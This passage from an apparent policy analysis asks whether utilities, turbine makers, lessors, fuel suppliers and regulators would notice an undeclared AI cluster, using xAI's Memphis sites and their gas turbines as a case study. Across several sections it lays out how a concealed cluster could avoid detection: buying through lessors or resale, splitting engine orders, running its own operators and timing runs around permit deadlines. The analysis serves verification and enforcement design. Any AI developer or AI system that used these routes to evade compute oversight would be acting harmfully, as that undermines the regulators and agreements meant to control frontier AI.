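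The terms of the deal would show whether a utility had gone further. According to Sink's letter to the TVA's board, MLGW charged xAI, whose AI site had been publicly announced, the same rates as similar customers and had not recruited it. If a utility supplied a hidden cluster on those ordinary terms, a prosecutor would have little evidence against it. If the operator instead paid double the usual rate and the utility kept the account out of its normal records, the premium would look like the inflated price in the *Lauria* list.

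A small utility could also have trouble if the cluster accounts for a large share of its sales. Opponents of the xAI connection put 150 MW at five percent of MLGW's daily load, but a load of that size could be most of a rural cooperative's business. The cooperative's managers would have strong reasons to keep the customer, and if they knew about the breach, a court following *Lauria* could treat that dependence as evidence of intent.

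Utilities could reasonably be held to a higher standard than the recent Supreme Court decisions suggest. Twitter had a distant relationship with an enormous number of users, whereas a utility knows exactly where its 150 MW customer is and supplies power that the cluster can't run without. In the *Taamneh* ruling, the Court noted that judges often weigh knowledge and assistance together, so that more of one can make up for less of the other. A utility that truly knew of the breach and kept supplying something so essential would therefore have a weaker defence than Twitter did. Its defence would be stronger if it supplied a landlord rather than the cluster's operator. The gun makers sold to distributors, who sold to dealers, and the Court wanted some reason to believe that the makers followed what the dealers did. A utility could similarly argue that it didn't follow what its customer's tenant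 did.

Regulation could also make electricity more like morphine, which was a restricted product because the law required registration and order forms. If a government required a permit for every AI connection above, say, 10 MW, a utility that supplied one without a permit would have broken a clear rule. Prosecutors would need to prove only that the utility had made the connection without a permit, not what its managers intended for the cluster.

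### The duty to serve

Unlike most merchants, a public utility often cannot turn away a buyer it distrusts. Sink wrote in an August 2024 letter that MLGW is the only provider in Memphis and that the law forbids it to refuse anyone service that can "reasonably be demanded and furnished". The letter gives the utility's side of a dispute, since Sink was answering an environmental group that opposed the xAI connection. But local monopolies normally have obligations of this kind, because a customer refused by the only supplier has nowhere else to go.

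A utility's duty to supply every qualifying customer helps a cheat, who can get power by meeting the normal conditions, without having to persuade the utility. The duty also helps the utility if prosecutors later call it an accomplice, because it can say that it treated this customer like the rest, as it was obliged to. A utility that refused on a hunch might have to justify the refusal to a court or regulator.

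But the duty covers only service that a customer can "reasonably" demand, and MLGW made xAI wait for studies, upgrades and approval from the TVA's board. A government could add proof of registration to these conditions. Without that requirement, a utility's lawyers might argue about whether a customer can reasonably demand power for an illegal cluster, and the utility would probably keep supplying it in the meantime. The duty to serve, as Sink describes it, doesn't prevent a utility from reporting the customer to the authorities while continuing to supply it.

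### What can leniency offer a supplier?

A utility that has broken no rule has nothing to confess, and it may even lose revenue by reporting the cluster, because the enforcer would shut down a paying customer.

An invented example shows how much the rules affect a utility's incentive to report. A cluster that draws a constant 150 MW uses 1,314,000 megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour, the customer pays about $79 million a year. If the utility keeps 10 percent as profit, it earns about $7.9 million a year from the contract. The table covers one year and assumes that the utility is sure of the breach, that reporting brings full immunity but ends the contract at once, and that the government may add a penalty for silence, an award for reporting, or both.

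| Rules in force | Value of silence | Value of reporting | Which pays more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty and no award | $7.9 million | $0 | Silence |
| 5% chance of a $100 million penalty | $2.9 million | $0 | Silence |
| $10 million award | $7.9 million | $10 million | Reporting |
| Both the penalty and the award | $2.9 million | $10 million | Reporting |

In the second row, the expected penalty is 5 percent of $100 million, or $5 million, which leaves $2.9 million of the $7.9 million profit. Immunity alone therefore doesn't make reporting worthwhile in this example, even when the utility is liable, because the chance of being caught would have to exceed 7.9 percent. The $10 million award is enough by itself to make reporting worthwhile, but only narrowly. At $78 per megawatt-hour, the price implied by Patel and Nishball's estimate, the yearly profit would be $10.2 million, which is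 more than the award.

A company has more reason to stay silent when the contract is longer. Over five years, the profit is $39 million. A 5 percent chance of discovery each year adds up to about 23 percent, for an expected penalty of about $23 million. Silence is worth roughly $17 million, or $13 million if discovery also ends the contract, both more than a single $10 million award. To persuade a company to report, an award would have to grow with the value of the contract the company gives up.

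### What the sum leaves out

The example assumes that the utility is sure of a breach, but it would usually have only a suspicion. If the utility loses the customer whenever it reports, and only correct reports earn the award, then under the most favourable rules in the table reporting is profitable only if the utility thinks a breach is at least about 53 percent likely. If the report stays confidential and an innocent customer never hears of it, the utility keeps that customer's business, and reporting is profitable at any level of suspicion. Confidential handling could bring in many more reports for the same award, though the enforcer would have to investigate more false alarms.

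The sum also treats the utility as caring only about profit. A city-owned utility like MLGW has no shareholders, but it may have counted on the new customer's revenue to pay for equipment, and its other customers could have to cover the cost if that revenue stopped. Managers of any utility may worry that a reputation for reporting customers will drive away the next data center. But a scandal could cost a utility far more than the penalty, especially if it needs its regulator's approval to raise prices.

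A company reports only when someone inside it decides to. An engineer who has seen the servers earns the same salary whether or not the utility keeps the contract, so the $7.9 million hardly affects the engineer's decision. But reporting could end the engineer's job, and perhaps a career in a small industry where employers know one another. An award of $10 million would outweigh that risk for almost anyone, but only if the rules paid it to the employee and not to the company. An executive whose bonus depends on sales growth has more reason to keep quiet, but also more reason to fear prosecution if the executive approved a false record. That executive might accept leniency even if the company as a whole had broken no rule and so didn't need it.

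The relevant knowledge may also be split between employees. An engineer might know that the building holds AI chips, while a lawyer has read the list of declared sites. Unless they talk, nobody at the utility knows about the breach, and neither has reason to think there is anything to report.

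## How did xAI power its Memphis clusters, and what part did the utility play?

xAI bought part of its electricity from the local utility at its first Memphis site, Colossus 1, and almost none at its second, Colossus 2. It made the rest with gas turbines, many of them on trailers. Neither site was secret. xAI announced both, and its founder, Elon Musk, writes about them on X, the social network he owns. They are good evidence of how far a developer can do without a utility, but they cannot show whether anyone would notice a cluster whose owner was trying to hide it.

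SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in early 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI, though the court papers still use the old name.

| | Colossus 1 | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Former Electrolux factory in a Memphis industrial park | Existing building on Tulane Road, Memphis, near the Mississippi line |
| Electricity from MLGW | 8 MW at first, 150 MW by May 2025 | About 0.5 MW in July 2025 |
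| Largest known turbine fleet | 35 (about 420 MW) | 69 (about 1,775 MW) |
| Where the turbines stand | At the data center | About a mile away, in Southaven, Mississippi |
| Gas | Through MLGW's pipes | Supplier unclear |
| Air-pollution regulator | Shelby County Health Department | Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality |

### Colossus 1: turbines until the grid caught up

The industrial park around Colossus 1 also houses a steelworks and a TVA power station, so it had better utility connections than most places. Even so, when xAI moved in during 2024, the existing substation could spare only 8 MW, enough to power the computing hardware for about 5,300 H100 chips. MLGW planned to raise the supply to 50 MW and then 150 MW. In a 2024 fact sheet, MLGW said it had to upgrade a transmission line before the site could draw the full 150 MW.

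The TVA's board approved the 150 MW in November 2024, and the site was receiving it by May 2025. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and MLGW was building a second substation to supply it. MLGW expected to deliver the additional power by December 2025 if the TVA agreed.

xAI did not wait for any of this. By 12 June 2024 it had installed at least 16 turbines that could produce 105 MW, about 13 times what the old substation supplied. That figure comes from a letter to Musk by Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee that oversees energy in the House of Representatives, which House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) published. By the spring of 2025 the site had 35 turbines. Environmental groups put their capacity at about 420 MW, nearly three times the grid supply.

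The utility, MLGW, wrote in May 2025 that it "has no role in xAI's use of turbines" and no authority over any power a customer makes behind the meter. That was true of the electricity, but MLGW also listed the gas service it provided. The site drew gas from a 16-inch main, xAI had paid for an 8-inch branch to increase the flow, and it bought the gas at the normal commercial rate. By 2024 xAI had also signed a firm transmission agreement, which reserves space in MLGW's pipeline. Customers normally use such agreements to move gas bought from another supplier.

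The utility therefore supplied only part of the site's electricity, but it still delivered the gas for the turbines. Turbines of this kind turn roughly a third of the energy in gas into electricity, so the gas would have contained about three times as much energy as the electricity it replaced. Anyone reading MLGW's gas records could have seen that the site was using far more gas than a data center needs for heating.

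MLGW was in a weak position to refuse xAI service. It had a legal duty to serve, and it pointed out that the TVA could cancel its contract, and with it the city's power supply, if MLGW discriminated between customers.

Utility officials signed nondisclosure agreements about the project, but these had limited effect because xAI had announced the cluster. Residents objected to the turbines, MLGW had to explain its part, and by 2025 it was publishing details of xAI's supply. A hidden cluster would have no announcement and perhaps no objectors, so similar agreements might keep a utility quiet for years. xAI also restricted what its own staff could say. After the company paused work in 2026 on a water-recycling plant it had promised Memphis, the project manager declined to comment and mentioned "a strict gag order", according to Pallone.

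### Colossus 2: half a megawatt from the utility

xAI first asked MLGW for 260 MW for the Tulane Road site, and the two later discussed up to 1,100 MW. In May 2025 the utility was still waiting for a final request, so it had not begun a system impact study. On 22 July MLGW (2025) announced that it was supplying about 0.5 MW to the site under an ordinary service agreement and was not powering the supercomputer. It referred questions about what would power Colossus 2 to xAI.

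In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former gas-fired power plant in Southaven, just across the state line. The seller was the power company Duke Energy, according to Tom's Hardware's *xAI's new gas turbine facility gets halfway*. On 25 July xAI's vice-president of operations emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) about plans to install turbines there. MDEQ replied on 29 July that the turbines needed no air permit, and the first three arrived on 1 August, ten days after MLGW's announcement. These dates come from the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which began the civil-rights organisation's lawsuit against xAI.

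The public learned of the plan almost at once from the Daily Memphian's *Plans for Southaven xAI site could mean more air emissions for Memphis* (2025). The subsidiary's name did little to hide xAI's involvement, because xAI's vice-president wrote to the regulator on xAI's behalf. A company that wanted secrecy would have left its name out of the correspondence.

Gaffney writes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the gas burns in Mississippi and the electricity crosses into Tennessee, and that the grid could not deliver enough power on the company's timetable. By November 2025, 18 turbines were powering the data center. In 2026 Cleanview, an energy-data firm, reported that Colossus 2 housed roughly 550,000 of Nvidia's newer chips and had no utility power. Cleanview relied partly on a statement MLGW had made a year earlier, so it could have missed a later connection.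 But a connection large enough to matter would have needed a study, a substation and the TVA's approval, and the turbine fleet was by then growing faster than ever.

One of the world's largest AI clusters therefore seems to have run for at least six months with no grid electricity for its computers, which is long enough for a large training run. The turbines could also power the whole site. Epoch AI's figures imply a peak demand of about 1,740 MW including cooling, slightly less than the 1,775 MW that the turbines could produce in July 2026.

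MLGW could still have told an enforcer Colossus 2's address, who the customer was and that it wanted hundreds of megawatts, but only because xAI had asked it for power. A cheat who planned to generate everything on site would have no reason to ask. MLGW would then have seen an existing building that used as much electricity as about 400 homes, which is a tenth of the load at which it requires a system impact study.

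It is unclear who supplies gas to the turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. In May 2025 MLGW served the Tulane Road site through a small domestic gas line and was studying whether it could provide more. But MLGW is the gas utility only for Shelby County, Tennessee, so another company probably supplies the turbines. If they convert a third of the gas's energy into electricity, running all 69 at full power would take roughly 18 million cubic feet an hour.

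xAI has also drawn closer to the companies that own turbines. It formed a partnership called Stateline Power Solutions with Solaris Energy Infrastructure, which seems to have provided the turbines for Colossus 1, according to 512 Pixels' *xAI May Turn to North Mississippi for Powering Second Memphis Site*. In 2026 Musk spent about $1 billion on a company that owns and operates one of the world's largest fleets of mobile gas turbines, Pallone wrote.

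### How many turbines were there?

Published counts of the turbines differ by dozens, and the differences are largest in 2026. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) relied on a satellite photograph from 14 April that showed 33 at Southaven. In June, Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported 57. A month later, Stanciuc's *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (2026) reported 59, based on regulators' emails. By the end of July the total was 69.

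| Date | Site | Turbines | Capacity | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Colossus 1 | At least 16 | 105 MW | Environmental groups, cited by House Energy and Commerce Democrats |
| Spring 2025 | Colossus 1 | 35 | About 420 MW | Aerial images |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 15 | | Shelby County's permit |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 24 | | Thermal images |
| August 2025 | Colossus 2 | 18 | 400.5 MW | xAI's consultant, quoted by the NAACP |
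| January 2026 | Colossus 2 | 27 | At least 495 MW | Aerial photographs, NAACP |
| 14 April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 33 | | Satellite photograph, NAACP |
| 9 May 2026 | Colossus 2 | 57 | | xAI's court filing, cited by House Energy and Commerce Democrats |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 60 | At least 1,445 MW | The same filing |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 59 | | Regulators' emails, Stanciuc |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | Mississippi regulators, Gaffney |

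Some of the figures measure different things. In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1, but the images showed all the turbines on the site, including at least nine that the permit did not cover. The turbines on a site also don't all run at once. Thermal images taken from the air over Southaven on 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines operating.

Other differences come from the speed of construction. If both the satellite photograph of 14 April and xAI's court filing are right, xAI added 24 turbines in the next 25 days. Anyone who relied on that photograph in early May would have missed about two-fifths of the turbines.

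xAI's own reports to the regulator sometimes ran behind events as well. On 6 September 2025 its consultant, Trinity Consultants, told MDEQ that the plan was for 17 turbines. According to a list of arrival dates that Trinity sent in November, 18 had been there since the end of August.

Outsiders who tried to identify the turbines from scattered documents also made mistakes. Tom's Hardware repeated an estimate that Southaven had seven Titan 350 turbines of more than 35 MW each, whereas Trinity had described 18 smaller ones of three different models. The number of turbines is a poor guide to their total capacity. Between January and July 2026, the number at Southaven grew about 2.6 times but their capacity grew 3.6 times, because the later turbines were larger on average.

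Stanciuc and Gaffney both write that the true number of turbines was about twice what xAI had acknowledged. They were probably comparing it with the public figures from the spring, which were around 30. In a court filing it amended on 13 July, xAI reported 57 turbines for early May and 60 for June, so by then it had acknowledged nearly all of them.

Most of the corrections to the record came from xAI's opponents. The NAACP's lawyers collected the consultant's emails to MDEQ, along with satellite images and photographs taken from a small plane. After they sued, an xAI employee gave the court a sworn declaration with the arrival dates. Pallone wrote that such lawsuits had provided "some of the only transparency" about the company. MDEQ had been receiving updates from the consultant since August 2025, but much of what it knew became public only when others obtained the emails. MLGW had nothing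 to contribute because the power from Southaven never passed through its meters.

All these people were counting turbines at a site they already knew about, which is far easier than finding an unknown site.

A date in Pallone's letter is almost certainly wrong. Pallone wrote that Colossus 1 grew to 35 turbines between June 2025 and March 2026, but one of the articles cited for that total appeared in April 2025, when environmental groups had already counted 35 in aerial images. Both years are probably one too late. Growth from June 2024 to March 2025 would fit the images and follow on from the 16 turbines that Pallone reports for June 2024. The error makes it appear that xAI kept adding turbines at Colossus 1 after the grid supply arrived, whereas the fall from 35 in the spring of 2025 to 24 in July suggests that xAI was removing them.

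### Did the turbines need air permits?

The legal dispute over the turbines concerns air pollution. In Mississippi, anyone who builds a new stationary source of pollution normally needs a permit first. If the source could emit 250 tons or more of a regulated pollutant in a year, the federal Clean Air Act also requires a stricter permit and the best available pollution controls. The NAACP's lawyers estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and that 33 turbines could emit about 2,500 tons.

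xAI relied on MDEQ's letter of July 2025, which gave two reasons for an exemption. The turbines were "mobile", because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would leave within 12 months. The company has a reasonable case that it acted openly. It told the regulator what it planned, received a written answer in four days and kept the regulator informed. Shelby County's health department had also treated the turbines at Colossus 1 as exempt in 2024, though Pallone complains that it never made clear which exemption applied.

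Waiting for an ordinary permit would have delayed xAI by more than half a year. In August 2025, MZX Tech applied for such a permit for a separate, permanent set of turbines at Southaven, and MDEQ granted it in March 2026.

The NAACP's lawyers reply that a turbine on a trailer is not legally a mobile source. Mississippi exempts mobile sources without defining them, so the lawyers use the federal definition, which covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. They argue that the turbines are not vehicles because they neither drive themselves nor carry anything. They also argue that the turbines are not nonroad engines, because that category excludes any engine subject to the federal standards for new stationary sources. Those standards apply to gas turbines above a certain size, and all of xAI's exceed it. The lawyers add that even the smallest model weighs more than 200,000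 pounds once installed, and that xAI stood the turbines on concrete pads.

They also argue that the Clean Air Act has no exemption for temporary power plants and that Mississippi's rules provide permits for short-term facilities. If a promise to leave within a year were enough, a company could keep swapping its turbines and never need a permit.

The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) strengthened this argument with a rule that it published on 15 January 2026. The agency wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines as stationary sources, "even those that may be portable", and warned that a looser reading could leave such turbines with no emission standards. Nearly two weeks after the EPA's decision, thermal drone footage showed turbines still running at Southaven, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice,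 one of the two legal organisations representing the NAACP. By July xAI had added 42 turbines to the 27 on site in January.

### The lawsuit and the Justice Department

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens sue to enforce it. In May it asked the court to stop the turbines while the case went on. In June, three residents filed a separate suit over the noise. Gaffney describes the sound in nearby homes as a constant drone, like a plane that takes off and never leaves.

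On 15 June the federal government took xAI's side. The U.S. Department of Justice filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the NAACP's case as a plaintiff and then have it dismissed. It argued that cutting off the turbines would threaten AI innovation and national security, because the military uses Grok, the AI model that xAI trains at Colossus 2. The Pentagon's chief AI officer testified in writing that only four proprietary frontier models, including Grok, could currently support national-security work, according to Gaffney. Mississippi's governor urged the federal government to step in.

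Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* that in July the head of the EPA joined the request to dismiss the case. By then, the agency's own January rule was among the best evidence against xAI.

The Justice Department argued that it had the power to end the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits* calls the argument novel and warns that it could let the government end private environmental suits whenever they conflict with its priorities. On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to take part in the case but held that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Four days later, the department filed a complaint asking her to declare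 that the suit could not continue over its objection, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) describes.

On 30 October Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources and that MDEQ's letter does not bind the court, although she accepted that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Earthjustice's case page still listed this as the latest ruling in late November. The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, but the company has lost its main argument for needing no permit.

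The possible penalty is small compared with what the power can earn. The NAACP is seeking up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million for one violation that lasts a year. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview that AI data centers can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, four or five megawatts would earn enough to pay the fine for that violation, and Colossus 2 has well over a thousand. Air-pollution law can bring a power plant to public attention, but its fines would do little to deter a developer with this much revenue at stake.

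The most worrying part for an AI agreement is that Mississippi's regulator and governor and the US Justice Department all knew about the plant and backed the developer. The dispute continued because the law let a private organisation sue without the government's consent. A country could include the same right in its AI law, in case officials prefer to leave a favoured company alone. But the NAACP could use that right only because it knew about the turbines and had members who breathed the exhaust. A hidden cluster might not cause its neighbours any harm that a court would recognise.

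### From temporary turbines to a private power station

At the end of July 2026, xAI agreed with MDEQ to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The first turbines, which were supposed to stay for less than 12 months, had been on site for almost a year by then. Some turbines could therefore still be there almost two years after the first ones arrived.

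xAI is not replacing them with a utility connection. It is building a permanent gas-fired plant of about 1,200 MW, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *SpaceX оставит спорные газовые турбины ещё на год*. This is the plant that MDEQ permitted in March 2026, with 41 turbines. xAI's own forecast is that it will emit almost 425 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is a quarter of what the NAACP's lawyers calculate for the first 27 temporary turbines, from a plant with more than twice their capacity.

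The permanent plant will have about a third less capacity than the temporary fleet had in July. To keep Colossus 2 at the same size, xAI would have to build more generation or go back to MLGW and the TVA for the rest.

The campus is still growing. Around the start of November 2026, Musk announced that a data center called Gun Range would open by the end of that month and another, called Spam, in December. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, had already asked xAI, MDEQ and eight Southaven officials to confirm the plans for Spam, which nobody had yet reported, but none of them answered.

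## Which outside parties does self-built generation remove, and which does it add?

A developer that leaves the grid no longer has to deal with the utility, the grid operator and often the utility regulator. It instead needs companies to supply generators and fuel, people to install and run the plant, and usually a permit from an air-quality regulator. This exchange does not clearly make an AI cluster easier to hide. A utility rarely knows what a data center's computers are doing, but some of the new suppliers probably will, because engineers have to design a small private power station around the power swings of AI chips.

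The utility is uninvolved only if the site has no grid connection. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, describe some sites that keep a connection for backup and others that draw on a power station that also sells electricity to the grid. In both cases the grid operator still has to plan for the site. Taking over an existing power station may not avoid the grid operator either. In Texas, a developer that attaches a large data center to one generally has to notify ERCOT, the grid operator, and undergo a review by the state's utility commission. In May 2026 the commission approved such an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center.

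### What each outsider sees

| Outsider | What it sees | Can it tell AI from other industry? | Can the cheat replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility (drops out) | Address, load, site drawings | It can usually recognise a data center, but not its use | No, it is a local monopoly |
| Grid operator (drops out) | Size and behaviour of the load | Sometimes, from power swings | No |
| Utility regulator (often drops out) | Contracts and rates that need its approval | Only if the filings mention it | Only by moving to another state |
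| Turbine or engine maker | Buyer, number of units, spare-parts orders | Often, unless a lessor is the buyer | Hard for large turbines, easy for small engines |
| Lessor | Customer, site, running hours | Usually | Yes, if others have units free |
| Gas supplier and pipeline | Address, daily volume | Rarely | Hard, because few pipelines are nearby |
| Fuel haulier | Address, number of loads | Rarely | Easily |
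| Installer | Layout of the plant, cables to the buildings | Usually | Yes, though skilled workers are scarce |
| Maintenance crew or plant operator | The load from moment to moment | Usually | Yes, with the developer's own staff |
| Air-quality regulator | Generators, fuel, expected emissions | Only if the application mentions it | Only by moving, or by choosing exempt equipment |

The plant operator may learn the most. On a public grid, many other generators and customers help absorb a data center's swings in demand, but a private plant has only its own machines. At Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, the load jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, according to Holbrook and colleagues. xAI installed 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the swings and protect the turbines. The turbine operator had to deal with the swings, and the battery supplier needed to know what it was smoothing.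 The operator could therefore recognise AI training, but could not tell whether anyone had declared the cluster.

A secret project could employ its own operators, who would then be insiders but might still talk. It could also finish before some of the specialists are needed. A typical Caterpillar gas engine needs its first big overhaul after 20,000 hours, or about two and a half years of normal use, while a 100-day training run takes 2,400 hours. The plant would still need routine servicing and someone on hand every day.

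Installers are more numerous, but only for a short time. A large, efficient gas plant needs about half a worker per megawatt at the peak of construction, which would be about 75 people for 150 MW. Trailer-mounted turbines and factory-built engines should need fewer. Installing engines also relies heavily on electricians, whom the developer needs for the data center anyway. The same contractor might do both jobs, and then the power plant would add no new organisation.

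An air-quality regulator is harder to avoid, but it learns about the power plant's emissions rather than the computing hardware. Holbrook and colleagues assume a well-controlled plant that emits 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 150 MW running all year would emit about 145 tons. In most places this is below the 250-ton threshold for the strictest federal review but above the 100-ton threshold for a federal operating permit. The owner has a year after start-up to apply for that permit, so a 100-day run could end before the application is due. But the owner would normally need a state construction permit before building, often with at least 30 days for public comment.

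Even a permit may reveal little about the customer. Texas authorised a proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee, after checking that the equipment fitted a standard emissions category. The permit did not show whether the data center had a tenant, funding or a gas contract. Developers can also choose their regulator, as xAI did when it put the turbines for its second site across the state line.

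### Who makes the turbines?

Three companies dominate the market for large gas turbines: GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. Their combined confirmed but undelivered orders rose from about 89 GW in mid-2025 to 157 GW in mid-2026, according to an estimate 王 and 徐 (2026) made from the companies' public figures in *燃气轮机第二梯队争抢AI电力缺口*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing. A buyer of a heavy turbine now has to wait until about 2030.

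GE Vernova's own total looks larger because it includes reservations. At the end of June 2026, it had 53 GW of firm equipment orders and 63 GW of reserved production slots, for a total of 116 GW (Turbomachinery Magazine, *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW*, 2026). The company expected to reach an annual output of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, building all 116 GW would take nearly six years. It was already taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy had a backlog of nearly 70 GW and waiting times of three years or more.

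Having so few sellers would make an enforcer's job easier if cheats had to buy from them directly, but a cheat could get its equipment through a power developer or a leasing company, so its name might not appear among a seller's customers. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports that GE Vernova has about 100 buyers of gas equipment in 25 countries, and that a fifth of them are data center operators. An enforcer could compare those 20 or so names with a list of declared clusters in an afternoon, but would miss any cluster whose equipment was bought by another company.

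The shortage is also bringing in other turbine makers. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility won more US orders for large turbines than Siemens Energy did in the first half of 2026 (ServerNews, *Южнокорейская Doosan Enerbility обошла Siemens Energy по количеству заказов газовых турбин*, 2026). After more than 30 years away, Italy's Ansaldo Energia is returning to the US market with an order for eight turbines for a Texas data center project (Modern Power Systems, *Ansaldo returns to US market with Texas gas turbine order*).

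Piston engines give a cheat even more suppliers to choose from. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with data center orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid power, up from 12 a year earlier. Many of them make piston engines, which range from about 0.5 to 20 MW. Thirty-six engines of 4.25 MW would supply 150 MW, and a cheat could buy nine from each of four makers. These orders would not stand out, because factories and hospitals buy similar engines.

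Buyers can also find turbines on the resale market, where some of the sellers are failed projects and speculators who ordered turbines without having a site. In one sale, the buyer of a delivery slot paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included, which a well-funded cheat could afford. The manufacturer would probably still learn where to deliver a new turbine, but it might never learn that a used one had been resold.

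Building a power plant may also add lenders to the outside parties involved. A private plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing, or $750 million for 150 MW, and banks want a long contract with a reliable customer before they lend that much. A cheat with enough money could fund the plant without borrowing. Holbrook and colleagues think xAI probably funded its plant this way.

### Solaris and its customers

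Leasing companies let customers avoid the waiting list. Some now sell electricity with guaranteed delivery instead of only renting out machines, and Holbrook and colleagues call them "the new 'BTM utilities'" (behind-the-meter). VoltaGrid, Williams and Solaris Energy Infrastructure have all won large contracts. Unlike a public utility with a duty to serve, a leasing company can choose its customers, and it often adapts the plant to their needs. A leasing company that knew about a breach would therefore have a weaker defence than a utility against a charge of helping.

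Solaris also shows how dependent a supplier can become on one customer. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that xAI rents about 1,140 MW, or 67 percent of Solaris's order book, which implies a total of about 1,700 MW. That share has probably fallen since. Solaris signed another 600 MW contract in the spring of 2026 and now has 3,100 MW of generators, including recent additions, according to The Energy Mag's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Signs 600 MW Power Contract, Raises 2026 Guidance*. If xAI still rents the same amount, it accounts for about 37 percent of that capacity. A lessor in this position would risk about a third of its business by reporting its customer.

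A more recent contract comes closer to being secret. In February 2026, Solaris agreed to rent 500 MW of equipment to Hatchbo LLC for 10 years. According to Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback*, a securities filing described Hatchbo only as an affiliate of a large technology company in AI computing, and one of Hatchbo's officers had also signed papers for several companies that Meta uses to build data centers. This is weak evidence of a link to Meta, since the officer works for a firm that sets up companies for clients, and nobody has confirmed the link. Hatchbo had registered in Arkansas, but the state's environmental agency had no permit application from it.

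The public therefore knew the size of the deal but not the customer's parent or the site, while Solaris knew much more. The contract has since grown to cover a 660 MW power plant that Solaris will deliver and operate, with batteries and controls designed for AI workloads, according to The Energy Mag's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Reports $219 Million Revenue for Q2 2026*. A supplier can hardly design such controls without knowing that the customer runs AI.

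Solaris also has a reason to publicise its contracts, because it sells shares to the public. The headline of its February results includes "Power Contracting Progress" (Solaris Energy Infrastructure, 2026). A privately owned lessor would have less reason to announce anything, so a cheat would probably prefer to lease from one.

Takeovers can also reduce the number of outside companies. In July 2026 Solaris Energy Infrastructure announced that it had bought a company that installs, operates and repairs power plants, so one firm can now do the work of three. A developer that owns its turbines also needs no lessor. In April 2026 xAI's owner, SpaceX, agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion, according to its filing for investors, which Cleanview cites.

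### How much fuel does the plant need?

The fuel supplier is harder to eliminate because a gas plant needs deliveries for as long as it runs. The amount is easy to estimate. Assume that the plant burns 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) of fuel for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, which means that it converts about 34 percent of the fuel's energy. A 150 MW cluster then needs:

150,000 kW × 24 hours × 10,000 Btu = 36,000 million Btu a day

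A cubic foot of natural gas contains about 1,036 Btu, so the plant would use about 35 million cubic feet a day. If it ran on diesel, at about 137,400 Btu a gallon, it would need about 260,000 gallons a day, or about 29 large road tankers carrying around 9,000 gallons each. The table shows the same calculation for other loads, including the 100,000-chip cluster with generous cooling.

| Load | Gas per day | Diesel per day | Tanker loads per day |
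|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 2.3 million cubic feet | 17,500 gallons | 2 |
| 150 MW | 35 million cubic feet | 260,000 gallons | 29 |
| 210 MW, with cooling | 49 million cubic feet | 367,000 gallons | 41 |

The gas estimate may be slightly high for modern engines. Holbrook and colleagues report that one Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 MW of piston engines. At that rate, 150 MW would need 30 million cubic feet a day.

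A gas company would notice a new customer of this size as surely as a utility would notice a new 150 MW load, because it has to check that its pipe can carry the gas, agree on a maximum daily amount and install a meter. But its records are less informative than the utility's, because a fertiliser plant that makes about 1,000 tonnes of ammonia a day uses a similar amount of gas and also runs day and night. The company may learn that the gas is for generating electricity, since generators need it at a particular pressure, but not what the electricity is for.

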